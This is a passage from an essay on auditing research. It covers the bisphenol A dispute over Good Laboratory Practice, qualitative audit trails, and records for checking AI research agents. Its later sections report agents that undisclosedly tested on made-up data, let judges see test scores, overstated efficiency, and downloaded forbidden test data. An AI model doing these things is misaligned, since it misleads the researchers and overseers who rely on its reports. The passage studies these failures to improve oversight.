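per kilogram a day. Most people take in less than 0.5 µg. If this is right, the study would have found no harm from BPA at realistic doses whether or not there was any. In Mayo's terms, it was not a severe test.

Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, replied that she had chosen this dose because it produced the fullest range of effects, not because lower doses did nothing. In an earlier study, a tenth as much estradiol in the feed had enlarged the uterus in young mice. She added that none of the studies her critics cited had given estradiol by mouth, which requires a higher dose. These are good answers to the charge that her mice barely responded to estrogen. But by her critics' ratio, a tenth of her dose still corresponds to about 10,000 µg of BPA. The critics also said that BPA is as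 potent as estradiol in some recently discovered pathways, which her study did not examine.

Two earlier mouse studies found no effect from BPA, but they also found none from their positive control, a synthetic estrogen called DES. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program rejected both as unusable. Tyl pointed out that Frederick vom Saal, a leading critic, had himself recommended the DES dose, and said that nobody had ever replicated the low-dose effect of DES on the prostate. This resembles Collins's experimenter's regress. The two studies were insensitive if low doses of DES enlarge the prostate, but may have been good if they do not, and complete records of both experiments would not show which is the case.

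### What the defenders of GLP replied

In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009) agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion for using a study, but they thought compliant studies deserved more weight. Regulators can inspect all the raw data from a GLP study and reach their own conclusions, whereas journal peer reviewers normally see a summary. The standard tests had also been tried in many laboratories, so people knew how well they worked. All five authors worked for trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council, which had funded Tyl's studies. Several of their critics also had an interest, because they had carried out studies that the regulators set aside.

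GLP also does more for validity than its critics allowed. It requires laboratories to establish the identity, purity and concentration of the substances they test, and the tablet laboratory might well have discovered its damp powder by following this rule. However, such a rule helps only with faults that its writers anticipated. Becker and colleagues' point about well-tried tests supports the test guidelines rather than GLP itself, and a test can give consistent results in many laboratories without detecting the effect in dispute.

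Tyl made a stronger case on sample size and selective reporting. The study that first reported enlarged prostates from low doses of BPA had six or seven males per group, while hers had 28. With seven animals in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. With 28 per group, it has the same chance of detecting a difference a little under half that size. Small studies that happen to find a large difference are also more likely to be published in a journal than those that find none. GLP requires a laboratory to report all its data, which makes selective reporting within a study harder. But a larger sample does not help if the mice do not respond to low doses of estrogen.

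Tyl also listed academic findings that other laboratories could not repeat. In one case, researchers reported that mixtures of estrogen-like chemicals had an enormous combined effect, then withdrew the article when neither they nor anyone else could reproduce the result. Investigators later concluded that the data were fabricated. Peer review had missed the fraud, as Tyl says, but attempts to replicate the result exposed it, which supports her critics' view that replication is the better safeguard.

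### An inspection that found nothing wrong

The two sides also argued about the prostates of Tyl's untreated mice. The prostates weighed more than 70 milligrams on average, compared with about 40 in young adult mice of the same strain elsewhere. Myers and colleagues suspected that technicians had weighed some of the surrounding tissue too. Tyl answered that prostates grow with age and that her slides showed no extra tissue.

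vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, then noticed that she had given three different ages for the same males. The original article put them at about 14 weeks, her testimony to an FDA hearing at 24, and her published reply at 18. Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, said that the early figures were approximate and that she had since explained the ages in detail. She added that FDA auditors had spent 11 days inspecting the data and records of her rat and mouse studies, "with no study findings".

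Good records can settle the question of age if they show when each mouse was born and killed. The weights are harder to verify, because an inspector can confirm that someone weighed a prostate and wrote down 74 milligrams, but not that the tissue on the balance was all prostate. GLP helps a little because it requires laboratories to archive biological material, which another pathologist could examine.

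Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) suggested another possible cause in *Good Laboratory Practices*. About three years before the experiments, burning plastic had released BPA into the RTI laboratory and exposed animals there. If some BPA remained, the untreated mice might have received it too. This is speculative, but it shows how an event outside a study could affect its results without appearing in the study's records.

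### The same rats for both sides

US agencies tried to combine the two kinds of research in a programme called CLARITY-BPA. The National Toxicology Program's *CLARITY-BPA Program* describes a two-year core study of rats, done at an FDA laboratory under GLP and the test guidelines, and 14 university projects on animals raised and dosed in the same way. The university researchers, who included vom Saal, did not know which animals had received BPA.

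The core study used five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 µg per kilogram a day. Some rats received it all their lives and others only until weaning. Other groups received ethinyl estradiol, the estrogen in many contraceptive pills, as a positive control. At 0.5 µg, it clearly affected females. Myers and colleagues had given the dose in contraceptive pills as about 0.3 µg, so it is hard to argue that these rats were generally insensitive to estrogen.

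BPA had few clear effects in the core study. The National Toxicology Program concluded that some changes at the highest dose might be due to the chemical. At lower doses, differences appeared at one dose but not at higher ones, or in one part of the study but not another. The most worrying difference was at the lowest dose, where 22% of the females dosed until weaning developed a malignant mammary tumour, compared with 6% of the untreated females (p = 0.016). Females that received the same dose for life showed no such increase.

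Chance could explain this. The study compared five doses with controls in two groups of females, which makes ten comparisons for this tumour at two years. If all ten were independent and BPA did nothing, the probability of at least one P-value this low would be

1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

and the study looked at many other tissues. On the other hand, earlier research had already reported that low doses of BPA damage mammary glands, so this was not an arbitrary result picked out of hundreds. It would justify another experiment on that tumour at that dose.

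The university projects suggested the opposite. In *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies*, Heindel, Belcher and colleagues (2020) reported effects at 2.5 µg in the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart. Five of the twelve authors had signed the 2008 commentary against relying on GLP. In *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) argued that even the changes at the highest dose in the core study should not count as harmful. They work for a consulting firm and for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer.

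The documentation and blinding were good, but people still disagreed about what counted as evidence of harm. Toxicologists usually expect a real effect to grow with the dose. Many hormone researchers don't, because hormones can have different effects at low and high doses. The programme's shared design did narrow the dispute by ruling out some explanations, such as a difference in diet or housing.

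### EFSA changes its method

In 2023 EFSA cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. It had followed a protocol set in advance and considered studies whether or not they complied with GLP. In an annex to its published opinion, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA appraised the internal and external validity of the animal studies, a more direct test of the studies than whether they followed GLP.

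The new limit rests on an increase in Th-17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation. The European Medicines Agency objected that nobody had shown that such an increase causes immune disease, and that CLARITY-BPA had not found an increase. Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues, including Myers and vom Saal, support EFSA and reply in *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) that CLARITY-BPA never measured Th-17 cells. One CLARITY-BPA project did study the immune system and found no significant change in the mix of immune cells, according to *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A*.

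Badding and colleagues note that regulators in North America, Australia and Asia still see no significant risk from BPA at current exposures. EFSA could therefore be right to stop using GLP as a filter but wrong about Th-17 cells. Regulators who assess validity directly must defend scientific judgments that a compliance check lets them avoid, and some of those judgments will be mistaken. In December 2024, the European Commission nevertheless adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food.

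### Auditing an interview study

Qualitative researchers, who work with interviews, observations and documents, can't rerun an analysis and expect the same result, because much of the analysis is interpretation. In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed borrowing the audit from accountancy. The researcher keeps the raw data, notes on the analysis, a record of decisions about method, and personal notes on expectations and motives. An outside auditor then examines the process, to see whether the decisions were reasonable, and the product, to see whether the data support the findings.

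Suppose a researcher interviews 20 nurses and concludes that they fail to report medication errors because they fear blame. An auditor can trace the conclusion to a category called "fear of blame", then to the passages filed under it, and then to the transcripts. The auditor might find that only three nurses mentioned blame, or that several passages fit another explanation just as well, such as a reporting form that takes half an hour to fill in.

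In 2002 Janice Morse and colleagues objected, in *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research*, that an audit trail proves which decisions a researcher made but not that they were good ones. They also thought that checks at the end of a study come too late. If a researcher interviewed only nurses suggested by the ward manager, an auditor may notice the problem months after anyone could fix it. Morse and her colleagues wanted researchers to build checks into the work, for instance by analysing the first interviews before choosing whom to interview next.

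John Cutcliffe and Hugh McKenna went further in *Expert Qualitative Researchers and the Use of Audit Trails* (2004). They argued that experts sometimes reach an interpretation through an intuitive grasp of the material that they cannot set out in steps, so a missing trail does not by itself make their findings less credible. Goldman's theory supports them up to a point, since it does not require anyone to keep a record. But without a trail, readers who don't know the researcher have only the researcher's reputation to help them judge whether an interpretation reflects insight or prejudice.

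Defenders of the audit reply that these objections apply to a trail that nobody examines. Lincoln and Guba's auditor was always supposed to judge whether the researcher's inferences were sound. Sanne Akkerman and colleagues made this explicit in *Auditing Quality of Research in Social Sciences* (2008), where the auditor asks whether each decision is visible, comprehensible and acceptable. The trail makes a decision visible and may make it comprehensible, but the auditor has to know the subject and the method to judge whether it is acceptable. Tina Koch had defended the trail more modestly in 1994, arguing that readers may not share a researcher's interpretation but should be able to follow how the researcher reached it.

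Morse and her colleagues are right that an audit trail alone does not show quality and that early checks are more useful than late ones. Defenders of audit trails are also right that a competent auditor can use one to find faults that a reader of the final article would miss. If an article's authors report only that they kept an audit trail, readers learn very little, because they don't know who examined it or what the examiner concluded.

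### Checking the system instead of the work

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offered a general explanation of how this happens in *The Audit Society* (1997). Early company auditors checked many individual transactions. As companies grew, this became too expensive, so auditors took samples and relied increasingly on the company's own internal controls. They came to ask mainly whether the company had a good system for catching errors.

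Power argued that British governments of the 1980s and 1990s spread this style of checking to hospitals, universities and other public services. Judging directly whether a university teaches well is hard and often controversial. It is much easier to check whether it has a procedure for reviewing its courses and whether staff have filled in the forms. The university sets up such a procedure partly to give auditors something to inspect, and outsiders then take a clean audit as assurance about the teaching. Staff may treat the paperwork as a ritual and carry on as before, or they may change their work to suit what the auditors can measure.

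Much of the BPA dispute fits this account. Few officials could judge whether a strain of mouse was sensitive enough to estrogen, but any trained inspector could check a laboratory's records against GLP. The 11-day inspection of Tyl's studies was a real check of their records, and it became a problem only when people used it to decide whether the mice were sensitive enough.

Critics of Power think he made the pattern look more uniform than it was. Mary Bowerman and colleagues looked for it in British health care, policing and schools for *In Search of the Audit Society* (2000), and thought "audit mess" was a better description of what they found. Some checks also examined the work itself, as when English school inspectors watched teachers in the classroom. EFSA's 2023 opinion is another counterexample, because the agency had relied on GLP studies for years and then began to appraise the experiments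 themselves. Power's mechanism is therefore better understood as a common temptation, strongest where few people have the expertise to judge the work, than as something that happens wherever people keep records.

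## What makes a record useful for later checking

Whether an audit finds a fault depends on what the auditor knows and what the record contains. Two recent experiments measured how much the record matters by giving AI auditors the same research with and without its logs.

### Faults missing from the finished paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two publicly available research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that the underlying language models could not have seen in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and the agent has to build a program that learns which rows a hidden rule accepts. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. They looked for four faults:

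- choosing datasets on which high scores are easy
- data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the program under test
- reporting whichever measure of accuracy gives the better score
- post-hoc selection, or choosing which experiment to report after seeing the test results

When asked to pick four datasets from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82% of runs, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly at first, but after the researchers told it the best existing score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Neither agent clearly preferred the more flattering measure of accuracy, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions.

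Luo and colleagues found no sign that either agent trained on the test data. They had secretly given wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test items to detect this, so a properly trained and tested program would be expected to score at most about 80% or 70%. But the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had tested its programs on part of the data, or on data it had made up, and did not always disclose this in the paper.

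Luo and colleagues did find post-hoc selection in both agents, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. Each agent runs several experiments and uses a built-in judge to choose the best one. The researchers collected sets of five experiments in which the same one scored best on the training data, the test data and the validation data, a separate set meant for choosing between programs. They then reversed only the test scores. A judge that didn't use the test scores would have made the same choices as before. Instead, the share of cases in which The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results rose from 0% to 49%. For Agent Laboratory, it rose from 1% to 10%.

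The researchers tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults by assembling 200 projects for each one, half with the fault and half without. Where the agents had produced too few examples, the researchers added the fault by hand. A language model judged each project. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance level, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%.

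Even with the logs, the auditor detected only 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. In practice, far fewer than half of all projects may have a given fault. If 100 projects in 1,000 have it, the auditor will flag 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so only about 22% of the flagged projects will be faulty. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a project more closely, but not enough to reject it.

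The auditor was a model from 2025, and newer ones are much better at finding some kinds of error. Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a preprint in which 15 language models reviewed medical articles with deliberate mistakes in their methods. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the mistakes, while human reviewers in a 2008 study found 27%. Shah, one of Luo's co-authors, called the comparison a little unfair, because a model keeps looking, whereas some of the reviewers may have stopped at the first fatal flaw.

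These mistakes were in the text of the articles, so a good enough reader could find them. But if an agent runs five experiments and describes only one, no reader can learn about the other four from its paper.

### Structured records and scattered logs

An auditor can miss relevant information even when the record is complete. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that divides a project into hypotheses and each hypothesis into smaller questions. For every question, the agent saves the instruction, the resulting report and the exact state of any code. Scientists can search these checkpoints with separate AI programs called audit agents.

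The test of the audit agents used 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. 25 of the claims were altered to make the results look better, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was asked to find the altered ones. The test was repeated with five different selections of claims.

They scored the auditor with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the auditor flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

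F1 = 2 × altered claims flagged ÷ (all claims flagged + all altered claims)

An auditor that flags 25 claims, 24 of them correctly, scores 48 ÷ 50 = 0.96. One that flags all 50 claims scores 0.67, because it finds every altered claim but half its flags are wrong. One that flags four altered claims and nothing else scores 0.28.

With DiscoveryAgent's full record, the auditor scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268.

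Queen and colleagues ran the same test on Kosmos and on a general coding agent. Auditors had the full logs of these systems too, but scored lower. In the Kosmos report, the researchers had raised the stated share of the data covering one band of light from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary pointed to another file that held the true value. In the coding agent's report, they had deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to measure its final accuracy. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the log, but it was spread across separate experiments that nothing connected.

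The comparison between systems needs some caution because Queen and colleagues built one of the systems and each report contained different claims. They say the result holds after adjusting for the difficulty of the altered claims. The comparison between auditing with and without the record is easier to interpret because the auditor saw the same claims both times.

Every altered claim in this test contradicted something in the log. An auditor of this kind would very probably detect a change in the tablet laboratory's report from 50 mg to 55 mg. It would have no reason to flag the original 50 mg, which is wrong but matches the log. Queen and colleagues likewise write that their results measure how well auditors detect errors in research traces, not scientific correctness.

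Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper that described one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. Four had only the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. In the group with the audit agent, 14 of 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The difference is large, but with four people in each group, it could depend partly on who was in each. The study also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the checkpoints and how much from the audit agent, because the comparison group had neither. The unmatched findings may include real faults that nobody planted.

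The most convincing example was unplanned. In another project, DiscoveryAgent had to predict how mutations affect proteins and was told not to obtain the test data. An audit agent found that it had downloaded the data anyway, and identified the round in which it did so. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, restricted DiscoveryAgent's internet access and repeated the work from round six. They then used the audit agent to check that the later rounds had not accessed the test data. With only the final program and its score, they might never have discovered the leak, and even if they had, they would have had to start again.

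### The best of 40 models

A worked example shows why a record has to include discarded runs. A team trains 40 models, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. It scores all of them on the same 1,000 test questions and publishes the best. The standard deviation of each score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or 1.26 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The highest of 40 values from such a distribution lies, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

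80 + 2.16 × 1.26 ≈ 82.7%

Suppose the best model scores 82.7%, and the team publishes a full record of that run, including the code, the random seed and the test questions. Anyone who reruns it will get exactly 82.7%. But on 1,000 new questions, the model will score 80% on average.

The score looks impressive to a reader who knows of only one run, because a single model with a true accuracy of 80% would score that high less than 2% of the time. But the best of 40 such models would do so about half the time. A reader who has all 40 scores can see that they cluster around 80% and vary about as much as expected by chance, so they give no good reason to think the top-scoring model is better than the others.

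Real models often fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between any two models' scores were 0.5, the expected best score would be about 81.9%.

The reader also needs to know the rule for choosing what to report. Suppose the team had named model 17 in advance as the one it would publish, and had trained the other 39 for comparison. If model 17 then scored highest, at 82.7%, the list of scores would look the same. But the team's method would have no upward bias, because it would have published model 17's score even if it had been 78%. After seeing the other scores, a reader might still suspect that luck raised model 17's score, but would have no reason to suspect that the team chose the model for its score.

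The team could also choose the winner on validation data and then score it once on the test questions. Choosing the winner this way would inflate its validation score but not its test score. The two agents that Luo and colleagues tested lacked this protection because they let their judges see the test scores.

The record has to show when the team adopted its rule for choosing which results to publish. A rule written after the results arrived could describe whatever the team wanted to publish. The team could show that the rule came first by giving an outsider a hash of it before the first test.

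### Choices, raw data and controls

A useful record states when and why the analyst made each choice, in enough detail for someone else to check. If the analyst writes "left out run 12 as an outlier", a reader learns only that the analyst thought the result was unusual. If the analyst instead writes "left out run 12 because the pump lost pressure at 14:10", the reader can look at the pump's own log and check whether the pressure also dropped in any run that the analyst kept.

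Researchers make some choices before they have any data. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it influenced, even though AI systems now help decide what researchers study. He proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. For example, the record could show that an AI system suggested testing ten tablets instead of fifty, and why. A reader could not learn this from a statement such as "we used an AI system to analyse the tablets". It helps to record the reasons at the time, because people who already know the result may remember them differently.

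The raw data matter because summaries leave out whatever their writers did not think important. When The AI Scientist v2 tested its programs on data it had made up, a log that gave only the dataset's name would not have revealed the substitution, but a stored copy of the data would have, as would a hash of the file if the reader had the original to compare it with. Raw data also let critics try analyses that the first researchers never considered, as the A-Lab's critics did with its diffraction patterns.

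If data are confidential or too large to publish, researchers can at least record who holds them, how readers can apply for access and how long the holder will keep them. An independent team can then check some results, as one did with the American air pollution studies.

A reader can tell from the controls and calibrations whether the equipment could have given a different answer. For the tablet test, the record should include the powder's certificate of purity, the date someone opened the bottle, the result of any test for water, and any trial on tablets of known strength. The date and numbers from a calibration are much more useful than a bare statement that the laboratory calibrated its equipment. In the OPERA experiment, readers could have seen from the dates of the fibre measurements what to measure again.

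If nobody tested the powder for water, the laboratory should record that too. A blank entry could mean that the staff lost the result, left it out because they disliked it, or never thought of doing the test. A line for moisture on the form would also remind the analyst to consider the test before the tablets went on sale.

### Links from claims to evidence

A record may contain all of this and still leave the reader to work out which parts bear on which claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that an agent's record should connect each claim to its evidence, and propose four measures of how well it does so:

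- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Suppose an agent writes a report on the tablets with ten claims. A reader can trace eight of them to sources, so coverage is 0.8. The report has 12 citations, and nine support the claims they accompany, so soundness is 0.75. The sources disagree in four places, and the agent mentions one, so transparency is 0.25. If a chemist takes an hour to check all ten claims, the audit effort is six minutes per claim.

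Google's Chain-of-Evidence standard largely overlaps with coverage and soundness. The measure of contradictions adds an important check, because an agent can support every sentence with a good source and leave out all the sources that disagree. Rasheed and colleagues cite an evaluation of The AI Scientist in which the agent tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method was more accurate but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The agent reported an improvement in training efficiency despite the contrary evidence in its own results.

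Contradiction transparency measures the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the agent reported. An agent that searches narrowly may find four articles that agree and get a perfect score while missing a fifth that refutes them. The record therefore needs to include the search terms, the databases and the reasons for excluding any source, so that a reader can repeat or widen the search. Someone also has to find the conflicts among the retrieved sources before the score can be calculated.

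Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a format for such links. They work at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and they complain that ordinary agent logs list thousands of model and tool calls without identifying the scientific claims. They accept that few developers will adopt the full format soon, so they also set out a minimum:

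1. Give each claim, table, experiment log and version of the code a permanent identifier.
2. Record what each of these came from and how.
3. Attach every score to the particular thing it judges.
4. Link each claim to its evidence, down to the exact value if possible.
5. Keep human interventions and rejected candidates in the log.

Simplified, the record of the 40 models might look like this:

```
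time   id       kind          content
09:00  rule_1   plan          report the highest test score
11:30  runs_1   experiment    test scores of models 1 to 40
13:10  draft_1  manuscript    "Model 17 is 82.7% accurate"
13:12  claim_1  claim         from draft_1; evidence: runs_1, row 17
13:13  check_1  verification  claim_1 matches runs_1, row 17
```

The automatic check in the last line passes because the number in the draft matches the one in the experiment. If the draft had given 84.2%, the check would have failed and a reader could have gone straight to the faulty sentence. To notice the selection, the reader has to follow the claim back to `runs_1`, see that it has 40 rows, and read the rule. This takes a minute or two in a record with links and could take hours in an ordinary log.

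Entries can be added to the log but not removed. If someone later shows that model 17 is no better than the rest, a new entry contradicts `claim_1` without replacing it. A reader can then find which other claims relied on `claim_1`. Yin and colleagues stress that recording a claim this way is "not a guarantee of truth" and only gives reviewers something definite to examine.

Someone also has to judge whether the links are right. If the same model writes a sentence and chooses the evidence for it, the link may be as mistaken as the sentence. Yin and colleagues therefore record for the reader who or what checked each claim. A check by a different model, a script or a person is worth more than one by the model that wrote the claim.

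### The cost of checking

A record is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than the research took, using only the report, the links and the cited sources. An agent fails this standard if reviewers have to rerun its experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs. Checking The AI Scientist's claim about efficiency this way took the evaluators hours, comparable to doing the research by hand.

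Making results cheap to check is a sensible aim, but comparing the cost of checking with the cost of the research becomes less useful as research gets cheaper. If an agent can write a report for $20, a checking budget well below that won't pay for an expert. It also seems wrong to penalise a record because reviewers have to rerun something, when a rerun may take five minutes and answer the question. A better test is whether people who intend to rely on a claim can afford to check it.

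A reviewer can save effort by checking a random sample of claims. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and the reviewer checks 20 of them. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, the reviewer will find at least one error about 89% of the time. If four are wrong, the chance falls to about 35%. So a small sample can show that a report has many errors, but it will often miss a single important one. If the record clearly links each claim to its support, the reviewer can instead start from the main conclusion and check everything it depends on.

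AI auditors also make checking easier, though they help with some kinds of checking more than others. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an article from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times, describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory. He found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but "does not yet reliably substitute for the human judgment that locates the flaw". For the tablets, an AI auditor could quickly calculate how much a damp powder would change the result once a chemist had raised the possibility.

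### An audit without its own record

Audits are research too, so other people may need to check them. In autumn 2026 an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website that presents an AI audit of 138 papers. Saez and Zucman are economists known for studying inequality and supporting higher taxes on the rich. Californians were about to vote on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. Zucman had co-written an estimate that the tax could raise about $100 billion (KJZZ, *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions*, 2026). Joshua Rauh of Stanford University calculated that it would cost the state $39 billion. Six days before the vote, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the audit in a blog post of the same title.

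The website describes its method in two paragraphs. Two auditors, one based on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra, each examined every paper independently. They recalculated the main figures from the authors' files and, where possible, from the original statistics. A third AI agent tried to refute each reported problem, removed those it refuted, and looked for others. The website lists 2,035 problems and rates 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number. It says 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction make the papers' claims look stronger than they should.

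The audit's conclusions were milder than these totals suggest. Pielke, who has published research on hurricane damage, wrote the following week that the audit divided the 147 serious problems into 53 defects and 94 "contested choices". The audit also concluded that the main results generally hold in direction but often not in size.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". According to *Proposición 40*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, he replied that many of the supposed errors were choices of method, and that other economists had already debated his papers and improved on them in later work. Jason Furman of Harvard University used AI to examine the audit and argued that it was biased. Cowen, by contrast, wanted a radical reassessment of the two economists' research and its policy implications, the column reports. In the end, 53% of voters rejected the tax.

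Zucman's point about method fits some of the findings. In one, graded moderate by the website, the auditors object that a paper treats corporate tax as falling entirely on shareholders, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. A different assumption would change the result, but that does not make the paper's assumption a mistake. Other findings are more like ordinary criticism of a study's design. A paper on Danish pensioners attributes a fall in savings to the rules for a cash payment, and the auditors point out that the same rules governed a health subsidy. Economists can test this objection against the Danish rules and data, regardless of who raised it.

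The totals are much harder to check because the author released neither code nor data, as Pielke and Kelkar (2026) complain in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*. Kelkar is a colleague of Saez and Zucman at the University of California, Berkeley, but Pielke says he has no stake in the dispute and considers Zucman's response excessive. He welcomes cheap AI replication and expects it to turn up both real errors and false accusations. He argues that "replications must also be replicable" so that people can tell the two apart.

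A fuller record would especially help readers interpret the 97%. The two economists may have consistently made choices that favoured their conclusions. But the auditors may also have looked mainly for problems that favoured those conclusions, since the third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. An auditor with that goal has little reason to search for mistakes whose correction would strengthen the claim. The prompts would help readers judge whether this happened, because instructions can greatly change an AI analyst's conclusions. The author could also have planted errors in some papers as a control, some favouring the paper's claim and some weakening it, and counted how many of each kind the auditors found.

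Readers would also benefit from the two auditors' separate lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one auditor found 60 problems in a paper, the other found 50, and 30 appeared on both lists. The second auditor then found half of the first one's problems. If it finds about half of all problems, the paper has about

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

of them. The two auditors found 80 between them, so about 20 escaped both. The estimate assumes that all problems are equally easy to find and that the auditors miss them independently. Two language models probably tend to miss the same ones, so the true number would be higher. A low overlap could also mean that many of the reported problems are not real, which the third agent's list of rejections would help to show.

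An audit should also record how its papers were chosen. Readers cannot tell whether the anonymous author ran the same audit on economists who oppose wealth taxes and left the results out. They also have no good benchmark for the totals. *The Economist* had the firm Refine check 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals in 2026, using AI models and a quick human review for serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, compared with 15 per paper in the Saez and Zucman audit. But only one in ten of Refine's papers had a grave error, whereas the anonymous author found serious problems in 69%. The two audits counted and graded problems differently, so neither comparison shows whether Saez and Zucman make more mistakes than other economists.

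A month before the dispute, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had reported a much larger check of published economics in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. Their software tried to reproduce the results of 4,452 articles from the data and code released with them, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. The abstract does not give the number of discrepancies that affect a conclusion. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, whose models are widely used for such work. But the workflow is open source, so economists who doubt a discrepancy in their own article can run it on the same files and see where the difference arises.
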